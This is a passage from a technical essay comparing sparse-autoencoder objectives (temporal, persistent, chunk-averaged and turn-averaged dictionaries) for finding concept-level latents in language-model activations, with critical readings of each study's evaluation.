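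$$-\log\frac{\exp\, s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\, s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity. The term is small when the group's activations resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those from other texts. The comparison with other texts matters because a group whose activations never changed would be perfectly steady but useless.

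Bhalla and colleagues then trained probes on the latents to identify which exam question each token came from, the question's subject, and the token's part of speech. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on the temporal dictionary identified the question and its subject clearly better than probes on ordinary dictionaries, and part of speech about as well. The temporal dictionary explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 76% for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, and the two dictionaries' labels scored the same.

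The result for identifying the question is less surprising, because the third term already trains the group to match a token with its neighbour from the same text. The result for the subject is better evidence about meaning if the test questions differ from those used to train the probe. Otherwise, the probe could predict a question's subject from a latent that responds only to that question.

### Is steady firing the same as meaning?

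In one experiment on Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the previous 25 or so, instead of the one just before it, which rewards latents for staying similar over a longer stretch. Accuracy at identifying which passage a token came from rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy on subject fell by two points and accuracy on part of speech fell by ten. This suggests that the longer-range reward made the latents better at recognizing a particular passage but not its subject.

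Steady latents can also keep firing after the subject has changed. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. Most of the strongest latents switched on and off near the boundaries, but some kept firing in later, unrelated parts. They suggest that the model may retain the earlier context. If so, these latents track information the model still holds, even though their labels don't describe the text on which they fire.

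A steady latent can also track style or length. Bhalla and colleagues compared pairs of chatbot answers in which human raters had preferred one as less harmful. Latents labelled "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases" were more active on the rejected answers. This was related to length, since rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and preferred ones 38. Another latent on the same list is labelled "the word the", so the temporal dictionary still contains token latents.

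Part-of-speech information didn't move out of the high-level group either. Probes found it in both groups about equally. The temporal dictionary's average absorption rate was 0.24, about the same as the 0.22 for a similar dictionary without the third term.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, point out that conceptual latents often fire at scattered positions in a text. For example, a latent for errors in code should fire where the errors are. Training that rewards similarity between neighbouring tokens discourages such latents, at least within the high-level group.

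The temporal method still gives every latent an activation at every token, so it loses less detail than averaging. Its main drawback is that researchers must decide in advance how many latents should be steady. When the high-level group held half the latents instead of 20%, probes on Pythia did nine points better on the source question and eight points worse on part of speech.

### Letting training choose how long a signal lasts

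*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* avoids that decision by giving each latent a number $r$ between 0 and 1, which training adjusts. If $f_t$ is the latent's activation from the current token alone, the decoder uses a running average $m_t$ instead:

$$m_t = r\,m_{t-1} + (1-r)\,f_t$$

With $r = 0$, the latent behaves like an ordinary one. Without new activation, its value halves after one token with $r = 0.5$ and after about 69 tokens with $r = 0.99$.

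Most latents had short memories and only a small fraction had long ones, a pattern that was similar across random initializations, training lengths and model sizes. This is evidence against the idea that token latents arise because ordinary training treats each position separately. Here latents could learn to carry information forward wherever that lowered the error, but most still responded mainly to the current token.

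The slowest 1% of latents carry information about context. A probe that used them identified the current subject nearly as well as a probe that used latents researchers had selected with subject labels. But a running average can identify the subject without any concept latents. If a slow latent responds to "cell", "enzyme" and "membrane", its activation is a rough count of recent biology words, which is enough to identify a biology question. The running average also makes it harder to tell which token activated a latent.

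Lubana and colleagues use the name "temporal" for a different design, which splits each vector into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new. They also divided the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves of equal energy, and measured how closely each dictionary's latents matched each half. Ordinary TopK latents had a similarity of 0.35 to the slow half and 0.54 to the fast half. For the predicted part in their design, the similarities were 0.75 and 0.18.

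In one story, the ordinary latents grouped different occurrences of "and" together, while the predicted part grouped tokens by the event they described. So the activations contain structure that changes slowly across tokens, which ordinary dictionaries represent less well. But the predicted part isn't sparse, so these results don't show that single latents represent the events. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the design also adds about a billion parameters, compared with about 16,000 for the running averages.

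### Why averaging changes what a dictionary learns

All the methods so far still require the dictionary to rebuild the vector at each token. Averaging over a passage removes that requirement. Suppose each vector consists of a part $c$ that stays the same throughout the passage and a part $e_t$ that changes with the token. Averaging over $L$ tokens gives

$$\bar{x} = c + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} e_t$$

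The first term keeps its full length. If the changing parts are unrelated to one another and average to zero, the expected squared length of the second term is $1/L$ of its value at a single token.

Averaging over tokens can have a large effect. In the earlier example, the subject of the text accounts for 2% of the squared length at each token. If everything else changes independently from token to token, the subject accounts for 2/(2 + 98/128), or about 72%, of the squared length of an average over 128 tokens. A latent for the subject then removes far more of the error than a latent for any one word.

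Averaging weakens incidental words much more than it weakens the typical vocabulary of a subject, because the words in a real passage are related and some of them recur. A passage about biology may contain "cell" six times, and a word that frequent still affects the average. A latent trained on averages could therefore still detect a long list of biology words.

### The census on Qwen3.5-9B

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues compared several training objectives on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents and was trained on the same billion tokens of text. For Mean-Chunk, they averaged the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained the dictionary to reconstruct the average. For Cross-Chunk, they trained the dictionary to predict the average activations of a neighbouring passage in the same document, which the language model had processed separately. Joint-Chunk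 combined the two objectives.

They then drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and gave a language model ten passages on which each latent was strongly active, all from different documents. A latent counts as high-level if it meets two conditions:

- one coherent concept or function is the best explanation for at least six of the ten passages;
- no single surface rule, such as an exact word, a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, is enough to explain them.

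In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8% of the latents passed, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. The sampling uncertainty is about three percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference. Across three other versions of Joint-Chunk, the share ranged from 29.5% to 34.4%.

These figures don't measure how common contextual concept latents are, because the rule is both too lenient and too strict. A latent that responds to any of thirty medical words would probably pass, since no single word or phrase explains all its passages. But the instructions count named entities as surface rules, so a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge might well fail.

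The format may also favour Mean-Chunk. The judge doesn't see the activation values, so it must infer from the passage what the latent responded to. This is easier for a latent that responds to the whole passage than for one that responds to a single token, even if both respond to meaning. Marking the relevant token for the ordinary dictionary would show how much this matters.

A separate score for the labels is even harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues told the labeller to look for a topic, style or purpose and not to search for a trigger word. These instructions will produce a wrong label for any latent that detects a word.

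The census also covered a temporal dictionary of the kind Bhalla and colleagues designed, and only 16.8% of its latents passed. The reward for steady latents therefore didn't raise the share for the dictionary as a whole, but it might still have concentrated the high-level latents in the steady group. For example, the total would be 16.8% if 34% of the latents in the steady group passed but only 12.5% of the others did. Separate results for the two groups would show whether the reward had this effect.

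### Backtracking without its usual words

For their backtracking test, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 passages in which someone revises a plan. They used 400 to choose one latent per dictionary and the other 100 for the test. They set each latent's detection threshold so that at most 5% of 208 unrelated documents exceeded it.

The language model then rewrote each test passage twice, once without the usual words and once with the words but no backtracking. The Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the passages without the words. The latents from the ordinary and temporal dictionaries each detected fewer than 5%, which is no better than the rate allowed on unrelated text.

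This is strong evidence that the ordinary and temporal latents depended on particular words. It is weaker evidence that the Mean-Chunk latent doesn't, because Wang and colleagues removed the words to which the other two had responded, but not those that might activate the Mean-Chunk latent. They acknowledge that the test is built around the token-level dictionaries. A fairer version would also find the words that raise the Mean-Chunk latent most, perhaps with Ma and colleagues' token injection test, and remove those too.

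The ranking was different on the original passages, which contained the usual words. The temporal dictionary detected the most of these, averaged over five kinds of reasoning. The ordinary dictionary's results also depended on how Wang and colleagues scored it. When they averaged its latent over 128-token passages and reset the threshold, it detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages, but correctly ignored 24 points more of the passages that had the words without the backtracking.

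The combined results are also less striking than the 66%. Wang and colleagues average the share of passages a latent detects without the words and the share it ignores when only the words remain. A latent that always fires, or never does, would score 50%. Three Joint-Chunk versions beat that baseline with scores between 59% and 64%, while the ordinary dictionary scored 47% and the temporal dictionary 26%.

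### Predicting the passage next door

Cross-Chunk should favour meaning more directly than Mean-Chunk, because wording that occurs in only one passage can't help predict the next. The averages of neighbouring passages have enough in common that an ordinary neural network could explain 68% of the variance in one from the other, and the sparse dictionary did almost as well.

Wang and colleagues tested the result by taking one passage and searching 749 candidates of equal length for another from the same document. They used only pairs with few words in common. The right passage was among the top five in 77.0% of searches with Cross-Chunk latents and 64.1% with those from the temporal dictionary. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. One pair of passages, about volcanic activity, shared no content words.

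This rules out latents that depend on one repeated word, but not ones that respond to a list of related words. Passages from one document can also resemble each other in style or format. Cross-Chunk has an advantage here because finding a neighbouring passage is close to the task it was trained on.

In all the chunk-level dictionaries, a latent has one activation for a whole passage, so researchers can't compute its top-token share or see which word made it active. These dictionaries are also hard to compare with ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues note that reconstruction scores aren't directly comparable when dictionaries reconstruct different things, so they compare each dictionary with a reference model for its own task. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also uses units larger than a token, but encodes each step of a model's reasoning together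 with the steps before it, so that the latents need to represent only what the new step adds.

### Averages over a turn of conversation

In an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Der and colleagues averaged over a whole user or assistant message. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents, with 128 active, on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. These dictionaries produce about 128 activations for an entire message, while an ordinary dictionary produces up to 128 for every token.

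In the clearest example, an assistant wrongly replies that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary dictionary's strongest latents had labels about digits and arithmetic, while one of the turn-averaged latents was labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

The evidence may not fully support that label. The other replies that most activate this latent are also wrong answers to puzzles about the highest number without a certain digit, so a latent for this kind of puzzle would produce the same excerpts. Testing the latent on the correct answer, 88, would distinguish the two explanations, because a latent for wrong answers shouldn't fire on it. A second latent, for wrong numerical facts in general, is more convincing because it also fires on a reply that gives 119 as the largest prime below 100.

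Der and colleagues compared the dictionaries in two tests. In the first, a language model received the labels of a message's active latents and picked the message from ten candidates. It was right 95.0% of the time with an ordinary dictionary and 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged one. In the second, it compared lists of labels from the same two dictionaries and chose the one that described a message's general characteristics more completely. It chose the turn-averaged dictionary's list 79.7% of the time.

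Averaging loses the details that identify a message, but the resulting latents seem to describe its general character better. The size of this improvement is uncertain. In an appendix, four versions of the judge preferred the turn-averaged list in 51%, 68%, 75% and 84% of comparisons, and Der and colleagues consider the 51% version unreliable. The labeller also received different instructions, with marked tokens for the ordinary dictionary and whole messages for the other, so some of the difference may come from the labels instead of the latents. Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

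The reconstruction errors show how much detail is lost. An error of 0 is perfect, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Dictionary | Error on averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

On single tokens, the turn-averaged dictionary does worse than predicting zero. The nested dictionary is an attempt to keep both levels. Half of its latents must reconstruct the average over the message, and all of them together must reconstruct each token:

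$$L = \sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}}_{\text{inner}} \rVert^2$$

Its error on single tokens is only 3% higher than the ordinary dictionary's. The nested dictionary also had a latent for wrong answers to puzzles, but its lists of labels usually ranked below those of the other two dictionaries for completeness.

### How much the objective explains

The ordinary objective treats each position independently and requires the dictionary to rebuild every token's vector, with errors weighted by squared length. These experiments help to separate the effects of those two features. The temporal and persistent methods change the first but keep the second. They make information about the subject easier to find, but most persistent latents still follow the current token, and the temporal dictionary had no more high-level latents than the ordinary one. The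 large increase in the census came from Mean-Chunk, which drops the requirement to rebuild every token's vector.

The requirement to rebuild each token therefore seems to matter more. All the dictionaries in the census used activations from the same model, so this supports the view that the objective is a major source of token latents. It also agrees with the earlier evidence that language models represent more than the next word.

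But averaging also removes most of the information about single tokens, so it is less surprising that a dictionary learns fewer token latents. Similarly, tokenized dictionaries need fewer latents only because a large table stores the token information. Even in the Mean-Chunk dictionary, about 65% of latents failed the test for high-level latents.

The strongest evidence for the objective would be a dictionary that reconstructs single tokens as well as an ordinary one but contains many more concept latents. The nested dictionary meets the first condition. The second could be tested by running the census separately on its two halves, with the same number of latents from an ordinary dictionary as a control.
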